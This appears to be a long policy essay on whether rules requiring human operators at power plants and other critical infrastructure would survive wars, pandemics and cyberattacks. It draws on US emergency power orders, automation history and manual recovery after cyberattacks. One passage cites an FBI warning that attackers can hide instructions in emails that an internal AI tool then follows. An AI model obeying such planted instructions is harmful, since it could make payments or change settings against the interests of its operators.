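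People also received high doses while preparing for the machine. Iida reports that building an isolation room and opening a hatch exposed the workforce to a combined 3,000 mSv, with a maximum individual dose of about 41 mSv. That maximum is almost a full year's normal allowance, and it came from planned work 13 years after the accident. The site still employs about 7,000 to 8,000 people in an average month, but their average dose was only about 2 mSv in the year to March 2025.

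Better robots could probably do more of the 2011 work today, especially inspection and simple repairs. Decommissioning is an imperfect test of this because TEPCO can spend months designing a machine for one task, whereas an emergency crew has to deal with unexpected damage within hours. Even a highly capable AI controller would need a body that could climb over rubble, withstand radiation and stay powered. Building remote controls into important valves before an accident may be more reliable than sending a robot to turn them afterward.

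The doses in the control room at Units 3 and 4 are also a reason why a rule requiring human control of equipment should not require operators to be physically present. Such a requirement might keep them in a contaminated room even when a working remote connection would let them run the equipment from a safer one.

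## Emergency orders that keep power plants running

Emission limits mainly protect people outside a power plant, so a government can usually lift them without putting workers in more danger. In the United States, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order a plant to run even if doing so violates pollution rules. Since May 2025, the secretary has also used the section to stop companies from closing old plants, renewing each order about every three months.

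### What section 202(c) allows

Congress passed section 202(c) in 1935, and the Department of Energy has held the power since 1977. The secretary can order temporary connections between power systems and any generation or transmission of electricity he judges "will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) concludes that this covers almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates.

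The secretary can use this power during "any war in which the United States is engaged", without finding that electricity is short. In peacetime, he must determine that an emergency exists because of a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, or "other causes".

For 80 years the section did not address pollution law, so a plant that obeyed an order could breach its permit. In the 2000s, Virginia fined the owner of a coal plant near Washington for pollution the plant emitted while under a federal order to run. Congress amended the section in 2015 to address this conflict. Under the new text, reproduced by the grid operator PJM (2024), a company does not violate federal, state or local environmental law by doing what an order makes necessary, even if a court later sets the order aside.

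An order that may conflict with environmental law lasts no more than 90 days. The department must limit it to the hours necessary to meet the emergency and keep environmental harm as low as practicable. The department can renew the order for up to 90 days at a time after consulting the relevant environmental agency, and Congress set no limit on the number of renewals.

The protection in section 202(c) covers only environmental law. If a reactor's owner obeyed an order to generate power with fewer operators than its license requires, the section would probably not protect the owner from the nuclear regulator.

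### Orders for storms and heat waves

Usually, a utility or grid operator (an organization that balances supply and demand across a region) asks for an order because it expects to run short of power. During a heat wave in September 2023, the department gave Texas an order that applied for four hours on each of two days. During those hours, one coal unit and 16 gas units could exceed their limits on sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxide, mercury, carbon monoxide and wastewater, but only if the grid needed them to.

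The Department of Energy issued 20 orders for Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, including five extensions. According to the department's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), one let PJM, whose region covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, run every plant there at full output for about a week despite limits in their air permits. Others let operators call on backup generators at data centers as a last resort. One such order, the department's *DOE Order No. 202-26-07* for the utility Duke Energy, cited an earlier winter emergency in which hundreds of people died after losing power. A few days of extra pollution is a small harm compared with deaths like those, if the order prevents them.

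Operators do not always use the permission they receive. In July 2025, PJM reported that an oil-fired unit in Maryland was permitted to run for only 80 more hours that year, and the department let the unit exceed that limit. When PJM applied for an extension in October, the unit still had about 80 hours left, so it had apparently not run since July.

Orders issued at an operator's request can also last a long time. From June 2017 to March 2019, such orders let two coal units in Virginia exceed mercury limits when the grid needed their power, while workers built a transmission line. The suspension lasted 630 days, but it was needed only until the line was finished.

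### From wartime use to regular renewal

A compilation cited by the Congressional Research Service lists 29 uses of section 202(c) before 2000, 22 of them connected with the Second World War. Between 2000 and 2024, the department used it for 16 events, mostly storms and heat waves. Grid operators and utilities requested orders more regularly from 2017, but there were still only ten events from then through 2024. From May 2025 to October 1, 2026, there were 23 events.

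The number of orders grew even faster, because one event can lead to several orders and many renewals. The trade magazine POWER counted more than 40 orders between May 2025 and March 2026. By the end of November 2026, the total was almost 90.

More than a third of these orders stopped a plant from retiring as planned. The department began issuing such orders in May 2025, apparently without a request from the grid operators concerned. By November 30, 2026, they covered seven plants.

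| Plant | State | First order | Orders so far | Latest order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.H. Campbell | Michigan | May 23, 2025 | 7 | November 13, 2026 |
| Eddystone | Pennsylvania | May 30, 2025 | 7 | November 20, 2026 |
| Centralia | Washington | December 16, 2025 | 4 | September 11, 2026 |
| R.M. Schahfer | Indiana | December 23, 2025 | 4 | September 18, 2026 |
| F.B. Culley | Indiana | December 23, 2025 | 4 | September 18, 2026 |
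| Craig | Colorado | December 30, 2025 | 4 | September 25, 2026 |
| Stanton | Florida | June 4, 2026 | 3 | November 30, 2026 |

All are coal plants except Eddystone, which burns gas and oil. Utility Dive put the capacity of the first six at about 4,300 megawatts, and Stanton adds more than 400.

### The Campbell plant

Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, spent several years planning to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant, which dates from the early 1960s. Michigan's utility regulator and the regional grid operator, MISO, both approved the plan. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in the later lawsuit, *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), they found that the replacement sources would be reliable, cheaper and less polluting, and would more than make up for the lost capacity.

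The plant was due to close on May 31, 2025. Eight days earlier, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered MISO and the company to keep it available. MISO had approved the closure without identifying any reliability risk.

Under the order, MISO was to use Campbell through "economic dispatch", which generally means calling on the cheapest available plants first, so Campbell did not have to run constantly. But it still needed coal, repairs and a full staff to be ready when called. Section 202(c) gives the secretary no power over workers, so the company had to retain or hire enough people to run a plant that had been expected to close.

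Consumers Energy joined the lawsuit on the government's side to protect its right to recover the costs of complying with the order from electricity customers. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the company had spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open. That is more than $550,000 a day since the first order.

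The Sierra Club, an environmental group opposed to the orders, estimated that keeping fossil fuel plants open in six states had cost customers more than $600 million, over half of it for Campbell (Daly, 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*).

The department and environmental groups disagree about whether customers got anything for this money. The department says the plant is needed to prevent blackouts and has pointed to alerts MISO issued when supplies were tight. Environmental groups say there is no evidence that Campbell has ever prevented an outage. The alerts show that the region sometimes had little power to spare, but not that it would have run out without this plant.

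### The argument over what counts as an emergency

The government's case depended mainly on rising demand. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to identify power plants critical to the grid and use every available legal power, including section 202(c), to retain them. A department report that July projected that demand would grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, 50 of them from data centers. A later order, *DOE Emergency Order No. 202-26-23*, warned that without decisive intervention the grid could not supply the expected factories and AI data centers.

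The July report estimated that supply would fall short of demand for about eight hours a year on the existing system. By 2030, it projected 817 hours a year if companies retired 104 gigawatts of plants as announced, and 270 if they retired none. Retirements therefore account for much of the projected shortage. But both scenarios counted only new plants already in advanced development in 2024, and according to the report, grid operators would not actually let demand outgrow supply so far. The figures are a reason to build more capacity by 2030, but much weaker evidence that Michigan faced an emergency in May 2025.

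In court, the department argued that Congress had defined "emergency" broadly and given it wide discretion. It called the limits its opponents proposed "nonexistent", according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026). At the hearing on May 15, 2026, the government argued that the secretary had "sole discretion" to decide, Inside Climate News reports.

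Michigan, Illinois and Minnesota replied that the Federal Power Act leaves decisions about which plants to build and close to the states. *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026), a Regulatory Review article by lawyers who had filed a brief in the case, makes a similar argument. It says that states and regional markets already plan for long-term demand, and that a temporary emergency power does not let the department replace those plans with its own. The department's 1981 regulations give this argument some support, because they let a utility seek help with an unexpected shortage but say it "must solve long-term problems itself".

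Judge Robert Wilkins asked Michigan's lawyer whether climate change was an emergency, since many people think that preventing future harm requires action now. The lawyer answered that state regulation and regional planning could deal with it. The question was awkward for the government too, because if a forecast of harm years away were enough to count as an emergency, a future administration could use the same words to favor solar power over coal.

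### The September 2026 ruling

On September 11, 2026, the three-judge D.C. Circuit panel ruled against the department. It held that the department may use section 202(c) only when a power shortage threatens serious harm and the department, rather than the states, must act immediately.

The court relied partly on the order of the Act's provisions. Section 202(a) helps states and utilities coordinate their supplies voluntarily. Section 202(b) lets a federal commission order a connection or sale of power, but only if a state or utility asks. Section 202(c), which needs no request, comes after both, so the judges concluded that Congress meant it essentially as a last resort. They also noted that states had regulated power plants for almost a century, and that earlier governments had used Section 202(c) only for short crises such as storms and wartime blackouts.

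A retirement that regulators had reviewed for years did not fit this description. The court warned that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). Under the ruling, the department can still issue short orders for storms and heat waves, when a grid operator may need relief from pollution limits within hours.

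### What happened to the other orders

The Department of Energy renewed its order for the Centralia plant on the day of the ruling. Within two weeks it also renewed its orders for Schahfer, Culley and Craig, and in November it issued a seventh order for Campbell itself, effective until February 12, 2027. It then issued new orders for Eddystone and Stanton, announcing the latter in *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026). None of the seven plants had closed by the end of November.

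The headline on Daly's report describes the department as defying the court. That is fair in practice, because the new Campbell order has the same purpose as the one the judges rejected, but it is less clear legally. The ruling concerned the order of May 23, 2025, which had expired more than a year earlier, and each renewal is a separate order. The department has also asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which normally delays a judgment's formal effect. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* reports that a coalition of states led by West Virginia supports a rehearing, arguing that the judges limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid". The dispute could reach the Supreme Court.

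Challenges to the other plants' orders had been waiting for the Campbell decision. The Craig case may be the most awkward for the department. In the critical commentary *Implications of Michigan case for Craig coal unit*, Best notes that the unit had broken down 11 days before Wright ordered its owners to keep it available. The owners therefore had to repair a unit they were about to close. Two of them asked the department to reconsider, arguing that it was taking their property without compensation.

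### Two-year exemptions from air pollution rules

The Clean Air Act allows much longer suspensions than section 202(c). Under section 112, which covers toxic pollutants, the president may exempt a plant from a standard for up to two years if he determines that the technology to meet it is unavailable and that the exemption is in the interests of national security. He can extend the exemption for two years at a time. The law does not require an emergency, a hearing or substitute safeguards.

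On April 8, 2025, Trump became the first president to use this power when he exempted more than 60 coal plants from limits on mercury and other toxic metals that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had tightened in 2024. The exemption postponed the new limits for these plants from July 2027 to July 2029. Later that year he exempted chemical plants, medical sterilizers and other industrial sites from various standards.

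Environmental groups challenged the coal exemptions in court in June 2025. Their best argument is that the required technology exists, because the EPA had found that most coal plants already met the stricter limits. But the Act leaves both findings to the president, and American judges are usually reluctant to question a president's judgment about national security.

The temporary exemption for coal plants mattered less after February 2026, when the EPA repealed the 2024 limits and left older, weaker ones in force. The exemption had spared companies from spending money on compliance while the agency worked on a permanent change. The EPA has also repealed limits on greenhouse gases from coal and gas plants.

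### How a 90-day order can last for years

Renewals can turn a short suspension into a long one without anyone having to justify the full period. By the time Campbell's seventh order expires, the plant will have been under emergency orders for 630 days, the same as the two Virginia units. The Virginia orders ended when a transmission line was ready, but the Campbell orders have no comparable end point because the department bases them on electricity demand, which it expects to keep growing.

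Courts move too slowly to review each order before it expires. Opponents must first ask the department to reconsider, and can go to court only after it refuses or 30 days pass without an answer. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the department or a court suspends it. The Campbell ruling came 476 days after the first 90-day order, when the plant was already under its sixth.

Delay also limits what a court victory can achieve. By the time a judge sets aside an order, the plant will have burned coal that customers may still have to pay for. Its owner may also have canceled replacement contracts or lost workers who did not want to depend on another three-month extension. The Congressional Research Service asks whether owners would make long-term investments in plants that stay open mainly under emergency orders. If they do not, the plants may become less reliable the longer the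 orders continue.

Two bills in Congress would narrow the power. One would allow the department to delay a retirement only if the grid operator asked and nothing else could meet the emergency. The other would require that an emergency already exist or be expected within six months, and would make every order expire after 90 days. The 90-day limit would achieve little by itself, since existing orders already last about 90 days and the department replaces them with new ones. A human-operation rule with a 90-day emergency waiver would have the same weakness unless it also limited the total time waived or required someone other than the official who granted the waiver to approve an extension.

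A war would make these orders harder to challenge. The court's ruling depended on the meaning of "emergency", but the war clause lets the secretary act without finding that an emergency exists. Opponents could still argue that an order was not temporary or did not serve the public interest, and the 90-day limit on orders that conflict with environmental law has no exception for war. They would find it much harder to argue that the states should handle the problem.

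The clause refers to a war in which the country "is engaged", without specifying a declared war, so a government might invoke it in an undeclared conflict. The department does not appear to have done so during the 2026 war with Iran, and its published list describes that year's orders as emergency orders. A formal declaration would remove any doubt that the clause applied, and could keep it available long after the fighting ended. In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), the Supreme Court held that a war does not legally end when the shooting stops, and that Congress and the president decide when it does. The United States remained formally at war with Germany until 1951 and with Japan until 1952.

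## Crises that favor automation and crises that favor manual control

A power station that is ordered to keep running during a crisis still needs people to run it. Crises that take workers away or make it dangerous for them to be near each other, such as military call-ups and pandemics, tend to encourage automation. Cyberattacks and failed software updates tend to encourage manual control, because they make machines unreliable and people who can do the work by hand more valuable.

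### Robots after pandemics

In 2020, many economists expected COVID-19 to speed up automation. Researchers at the Bank of Canada predicted in *COVID-19 and Implications for Automation* that employers would replace workers with robots and computers because machines do not catch diseases. They looked for American occupations that machines could take over and that also put workers at high risk of infection.

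Earlier outbreaks gave the prediction some support. Saadi Sedik and Yoo (2021), in *Pandemics and Automation*, studied the aftermath of SARS in 2003, H1N1 influenza in 2009, MERS in 2012 and Ebola in 2014. Their data, described in *What Pandemics Mean for Robots and Inequality* (2021), covered 18 industries in 40 countries from 2000 to 2018. They measured new robots per 1,000 employees and found that companies adopted robots faster after a pandemic, especially if it was severe and the economy shrank considerably. But four outbreaks are a small sample. H1N1 also spread during the global financial crisis, and companies often automate in recessions, so it is hard to tell how much the disease contributed.

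Robot sales after 2020 do not clearly show the predicted surge. According to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, factories worldwide installed about 384,000 industrial robots in 2020, almost the same as in 2019. Installations jumped to about 517,000 in 2021 and 553,000 in 2022, but were down slightly to 542,000 in 2024. They grew by an average of about 7 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, compared with about 19 percent from 2013 to 2018. Companies in North America ordered about 44,000 robots in 2022, a record, when workers were scarce, and about 30 percent fewer the next year. Two years into the pandemic, *Free exchange*, an economics column, found little evidence that automation had caused unemployment.

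Robots helped during the COVID-19 emergency. *An Analysis of International Use of Robots for COVID-19* (2021) counted 29 uses in 48 countries in the first year, though most did not displace workers. The Economist's *The fear of robots displacing workers has returned* had predicted slow change because machines could not do many of the jobs most exposed to infection. For example, thousands of New York transit workers caught the virus, but computers could not yet drive buses through the city. That obstacle was technical, so a similar shortage of workers might have a much larger effect on work that AI can already do.

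### Shortages when a machine is ready

American farming in the 1960s shows the effects of a labor shortage more clearly, because no pandemic or recession accompanied it. The bracero program, which began as a wartime measure in 1942, brought Mexican workers to American farms each season. The government ended it in 1964, excluding almost half a million workers. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel (2018) compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none. American farmworkers' wages rose no faster in the states that lost the most workers. Growers had adopted machines where suitable ones existed, and otherwise had often cut production.

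In California, machines harvested about 4 percent of the tomatoes grown for processing in 1964 and about 95 percent in 1968. Engineers had already built the harvester, and plant breeders had developed a tomato tough enough for it. A labor shortage gave growers a reason to buy a machine they could otherwise have put off buying for years.

British farmers mechanized during the Second World War, when the country needed more homegrown food and the army and munitions factories were taking farmworkers. The number of tractors rose from roughly 56,000 in 1939 to about 200,000 in 1946. The farm workforce grew too, because the government was plowing up millions more acres and brought in women volunteers and prisoners of war. Farmers also kept hundreds of thousands of working horses, which needed no imported fuel or spare parts. Most of the horses disappeared in the two decades after the war, and fewer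 people knew how to work them.

### Restoring Ukraine's power by hand

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, hackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) explains that the hackers took over the operators' screens and used them to open circuit breakers at substations. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia.

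The hackers also tried to stop the companies from recovering. They corrupted the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, so operators who regained control of their computers still could not close the breakers remotely. They wiped workstations, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded at least one call center with thousands of calls.

Crews went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. This took up to six hours, according to *Everyone Needs AIR* (2025), a paper on reporting such incidents. SANS and E-ISAC counted at least 27 affected substations and thought the true number was probably higher, while CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) puts it at more than 50.

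The crews succeeded because the breakers still had manual controls and enough people knew how to use them. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, credits a grid design that allowed manual override and says the companies took months to restore their computer systems fully. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reports that in February 2016 American investigators found all three distributors still running under constraints.

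SANS and E-ISAC thought that automation had made these distributors attractive targets, because anyone who controlled the operators' screens could open breakers at many sites. The same automation lets a company switch equipment without sending a crew. The case is a fairly easy test of manual fallback, because the outage was short and affected a small part of the country. An attack on dozens of distributors at once would have required many more crews, and distributors would have been less able to borrow them from neighbors.

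### Norsk Hydro and Colonial Pipeline

On March 19, 2019, ransomware spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum producer with about 35,000 employees. Ransomware encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment. Norsk Hydro refused to pay. Its smelters kept running close to normally, with more manual work. Its extrusion plants, which press aluminum into shapes such as window frames, relied more on computers for orders and production settings, and ran at about half capacity in the first days.

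Hydro took several weeks to bring most of this production back to near normal. In the meantime, employees worked from paper and set machines by hand, and the BBC reported that some long-retired workers returned to help. The company therefore depended partly on the knowledge of people it no longer employed, fewer of whom might have been available if the attack had come ten years later.

Colonial Pipeline had much less success with manual operation. The company carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast through about 5,500 miles of pipeline. When ransomware hit its business computers on May 7, 2021, it shut the whole pipeline to stop the attack from spreading. It ran one line, from North Carolina to Maryland, under manual control while stocks lasted. By the time it began restarting the main system on May 12, many gas stations in the Southeast had run out of fuel. Regulators had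 lifted limits on truck drivers' hours in 17 states so that more fuel could go by road.

The federal pipeline safety agency had inspected Colonial's control rooms in 2020. In 2022, it proposed fining the company almost $1 million, partly for failing to plan adequately for shutting down and restarting the pipeline manually. The agency argued that this failure had contributed to the national effects of the shutdown. Colonial had staff in its control rooms throughout, but they had no tested way to run most of the system when the company could not trust its computers.

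### The attacks and outages of late 2026

By late 2026, attackers were using AI to break into organizations faster. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces an FBI alert about ARTEX, an open-source AI tool that hackers had used since at least August against companies in energy, health care and other industries. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. The tool also lets people with little technical skill attack several targets at once.

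On December 5, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) that campaigns using AI had been targeting several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the government's official term for AI, under a presidential order.) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The methods the FBI describes mainly involve stealing credentials and data. The hackers who got into Ukraine's grid used stolen credentials, but these methods are not evidence that AI tools have already shut down power stations.

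Attackers do not need AI to reach badly protected equipment. In *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, Greig (2026) reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. Many of the devices had default passwords or none, and should not have been connected to the internet.

A series of outages in November disrupted Microsoft services, the National Security Agency and other organizations. Officials attributed most of them to technical faults, though the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident. The Associated Press reported that a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years, and that the director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on work to patch security flaws that AI had found. Organizations that patch faster to keep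 attackers out may therefore have more accidental failures. Staff need a fallback for when they lose their screens, whether the cause is an attack or an accident.

Cyberattacks can also be a reason to automate. The FBI advises organizations to let software revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, because a person would respond too slowly, and to have staff review the activity afterward. But it also advises requiring human validation before internal AI tools that read untrusted outside information, such as emails, can make payments or change system settings. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that such a tool then follows. A human-operation rule could reasonably follow the same division, letting software contain an attack while requiring people to approve sensitive changes.

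### What governments ask of infrastructure operators

Official guidance now treats manual fallback as a basic precaution. In CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, four American agencies tell infrastructure operators to practice running equipment manually and to test their backup systems routinely. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. Digital Watch's *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery* reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency recommends keeping response plans offline and preparing to keep records by hand.

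The Australian Signals Directorate published a more ambitious plan, *CI Fortify* (2025), in October 2025. It asks operators to prepare to cut their vital systems off from every other network and keep supplying essential services. CISA launched an American version in May 2026 that includes practice in moving to manual systems, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026). CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict their outside connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to their control networks. It also asks them to plan to run safely in isolation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

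Few plants appear ready to run by hand for that long. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 696 people who work in industrial cybersecurity. Only 15 percent said their critical processes could run safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control systems. Another 34 percent said they were partly capable of this, and 40 percent did not know. In a smaller sample of security chiefs, everyone expected operations to continue if the company's office computers were fully compromised, and 62 percent expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. Both groups were giving opinions, but the industrial cybersecurity workers, who are closer to the equipment, were much less confident.

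Isolating a plant also doesn't necessarily mean running it by hand, because a plant disconnected from the internet may still have working computers on site, including an AI controller. *CI Fortify* (2026), a more detailed guide that the Australian Signals Directorate issued with foreign partners, warns that isolation is likely to trigger manual processes, but its goal is to keep services going without outside connections. A plant could meet that goal without human operators if its own automation still worked. If attackers had corrupted that automation, isolating the plant would not fix it.

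### How manual fallback is lost

People forget skills they do not use. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation makes this worse, because it takes over routine work and leaves people to step in when something unusual happens. They then need more skill than they would for an ordinary shift, but have had less practice.

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, turning off different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing that an instrument had failed. A drill in which operators only open a valve on command would not reveal a loss of such mental skills, so operators also need to practice deciding which valve to open when the readings disagree.

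Experience in medicine suggests that skills can fade quickly after people begin using AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the colon. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22 percent afterward. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the difference.

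Organizations also lose knowledge when individual employees leave. In the survey Zorz describes, 68 percent of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create a severe operational risk. Managers may not notice this dependence, because exercises often leave out the people who would do the work. Security leaders reported that plant managers, engineers and operators had to attend only 58 percent of their discussion exercises on industrial cyberattacks, compared with 83 percent for the office computer security team.

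A manual-control drill may require a company to slow production or pay extra staff, and running by hand carries some risk of an accident. In a year without an attack, a manager who cancels the drill saves money and sees no harm. Companies let drawings, labels and spare parts go out of date for the same reason.

Some equipment cannot be operated by hand. The automated vehicles that carry containers at some ports have no driver's cab. A solar farm's inverters, which convert its output for the grid, switch current thousands of times a second, so a person can turn them off but cannot do the switching by hand. Engineers designed the F-16 fighter to be unstable in flight, and no pilot could control it without its computer.

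Removing manual controls can eliminate the need for cabs on port vehicles, and it may let a machine produce more because it no longer has to run at a speed people can follow. But adding handwheels, local panels or a slower manual mode after an attack could take months. Until then, a rule requiring operators in the control room would not help, because they would have no manual controls to use. The decision about manual fallback therefore has to come when engineers design the plant.

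### When people and machines fail together

A war can take workers into the army while an enemy attacks the software that might replace them. Suppose that a post is covered whenever either a qualified person or a working machine is available. Let p be the share of the time that a person is available, and m the share of the time that the machine works. If they fail independently, the post is uncovered for this share of the time:

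uncovered = (1 − p) × (1 − m)

The table uses hypothetical figures to compare keeping only people, only machines, or both.

| Situation | People available | Machines working | Uncovered with people only | Uncovered with machines only | Uncovered with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 98% | 98% | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Pandemic or call-up | 60% | 98% | 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Cyberattack | 98% | 50% | 2% | 50% | 1% |
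| War with both | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 20% |

During a pandemic, a manager who installs the machine cuts the time a post is uncovered from 40 percent to 0.8 percent. Sending the remaining operators away would raise it only to 2 percent, which the manager may accept to save their wages or release them for the army. But if a cyberattack follows, the post will be uncovered half the time. The order of events matters because a company can dismiss its operators in a week but may need years to train new ones.

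The formula probably overstates the benefit of having both automation and manual control, because the two can fail together. An enemy can attack when staffing is lowest, and people and machines may depend on the same phones and electricity. In Ukraine, the hackers attacked communications and backup power as well as the control systems.

Manual operation can also take far more people than a minimum crew provides. One of the Ukrainian distributors lost 30 substations. Keeping one worker at each around the clock would take about 93 people working an average of 54 hours a week, compared with about three for a single post in a central control room. In 2015, crews could move on once they had closed the breakers, but a company that could not trust its remote controls for weeks might need people at many of its sites continuously.

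An army would want many of the workers needed for manual control. Ukraine generally exempts up to half of a critical employer's eligible staff from mobilization, so a utility that had already automated its substations could protect fewer workers. Hydro's experience suggests that a utility could train office staff and recent retirees for manual work, but they would also need regular practice. Contractors are less dependable. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in its 2026 guide that in a crisis, infrastructure operators will compete for the same vendors, incident responders and suppliers of fuel and chemicals.

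## Would a human-operation rule survive a crisis?

The pessimistic argument about a human-operation rule has four premises. First, governments can use emergency law to suspend the rule. Second, they lift rules that reduce output. Third, requiring human operators will reduce output once machines can do their jobs. Fourth, governments may not reinstate a rule after lifting it.

If each premise had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that a government would lift the rule would be 51 percent, and the chance that it would never restore it would be 41 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and the premises are not independent, because a desperate shortage would make several of them more likely at once. But the argument is less certain than any one of its premises, and some premises are much better supported than others.

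### The case that a crisis would end the rule

Regulators can use an emergency statute to suspend rules that the statute doesn't mention. In September 1942, the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railroads, suspended state limits on train length for the rest of the war. It relied on a general power to deal with equipment shortages, congestion and other emergencies. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945) that this power did not expressly cover train length, but assumed, without deciding, that the order was valid.

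The best objection is that a president still needs some statute to act under. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. A federal human-operation rule that expressly barred waivers would put a president in a similar position. But Congress could still amend the rule, and legislatures can act quickly in wartime, as Britain's did in May 1940, so a strict statute would mainly force a public vote.

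The claim that governments lift costly rules is strongest for rules that limit capacity. Arizona limited freight trains to 70 cars and passenger trains to 14, so the Southern Pacific had to run over 30 percent more trains there. That took more locomotives and workers, both of which were scarce in 1942.

Governments have been more willing to keep rules that cost only money. *The Impact of the War Upon Labor Law* (Ziskind, 1942) describes a major but failed attempt in early 1942 to repeal the overtime pay required by federal law. Congress had already lifted the absolute eight-hour limit on government work in 1940, but it kept premium pay for the extra hours. A human-operation rule might likewise survive if it added to the wage bill without reducing what a plant could produce.

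How much a human-operation rule would reduce output depends on what it requires of operators. A country with 200 critical control rooms, each with ten posts staffed around the clock, would need about 6,200 operators working an average of 54 hours a week, too few to make much difference to an army or a national economy. Having them present would reduce output only slightly. Output would fall much more if they had to approve every action of a machine that could otherwise act in a fraction of a second, or if a site had to stop whenever one of them was missing.

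A rule that only requires people to be in the room is more likely to survive a crisis because it imposes little burden, but it may leave the machine in control. Supporters could preserve more human control by requiring people to make the decisions, though this would give a government more reason to suspend the rule.

The last premise is that a lifted rule may not return. The evidence for this is good in cases where the replacement keeps working, as it did after Britain suspended craft customs in the Second World War. California's nurse ratios returned quickly, but the nurses were still in the hospitals, and no machine had taken over their work.

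### The case that the rule would hold

The opposing argument is that governments are unlikely to order operators home in a crisis, because when operators were scarce, governments banned them from quitting, exempted them from the army and extended their hours. This evidence is extensive, but almost all of it comes from times when nobody else could do the work.

The threat of attacks on software is a better reason for optimism, because it gives a government a military reason to keep operators even if a machine normally does the job better. But a government may run short of people months before an attack and release operators it later needs.

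Replacing people requires equipment as well as a legal waiver. A minister can sign the waiver in a day, but fitting remote controls to a port's cranes may take months. Managers also have good reason not to try a new control system during a blackout. Crews might therefore stay in place during a crisis even if the law no longer required them.

That obstacle is much smaller in a grid control room, where operators already work through screens. An AI system that could use those screens might need little new hardware. If it had been advising the operators for years, letting it operate independently could look like a small step. The most important decision might therefore come in peacetime, when a company connects the system and gives it permission to send commands.

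### Full-crew laws on the railroads

State full-crew laws are probably the nearest precedent for a human-operation rule, because machines had already taken over part of the work. Early freight trains needed brakemen to turn handbrakes and couple cars by hand. Air brakes and automatic couplers removed much of that labor. Yet 22 states had full-crew laws by 1917, according to *The Administration of the "Full-Crew" Laws in the United States* (Garrett, 1917). New Jersey's law, one of the strictest, required six trainmen on a freight train of more than 30 cars.

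Supporters said the laws prevented accidents. Garrett, in a study published by the New Jersey State Chamber of Commerce, classified the causes of 170,661 railroad deaths and injuries in 1915 and concluded that a larger crew could conceivably have prevented no more than 2.4 percent of them. That figure understates the laws' possible value, because more than half of the casualties were industrial accidents in places such as workshops and wharves. Collisions, derailments and coupling accidents made up only 5.8 percent of the total, so by his count a larger crew might have mattered in about two-fifths of those, though he thought the true share was much smaller.

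Garrett's comparisons over time also provided little support for the laws. Casualties in New Jersey fell by 147 in the year its law took effect, but 124 of that reduction came before the law was in force. In Pennsylvania, casualties rose from 9,563 to 12,213 in the first year under a strict law, though Garrett did not blame the law.

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, Pennsylvania's legislature was considering a bill to repeal its full-crew law. Ten days after the declaration of war, *Trainmen to Fight Repealer* (1917) reported that local lodges of the trainmen's union were organizing against the bill. They argued that railroad property now needed guarding and that a larger crew protected a train better. The union's national president also said the extra man was needed more than ever. The war had given the rule's defenders a new argument, and an attack on software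 might similarly give control room operators a new argument for a human-operation rule.

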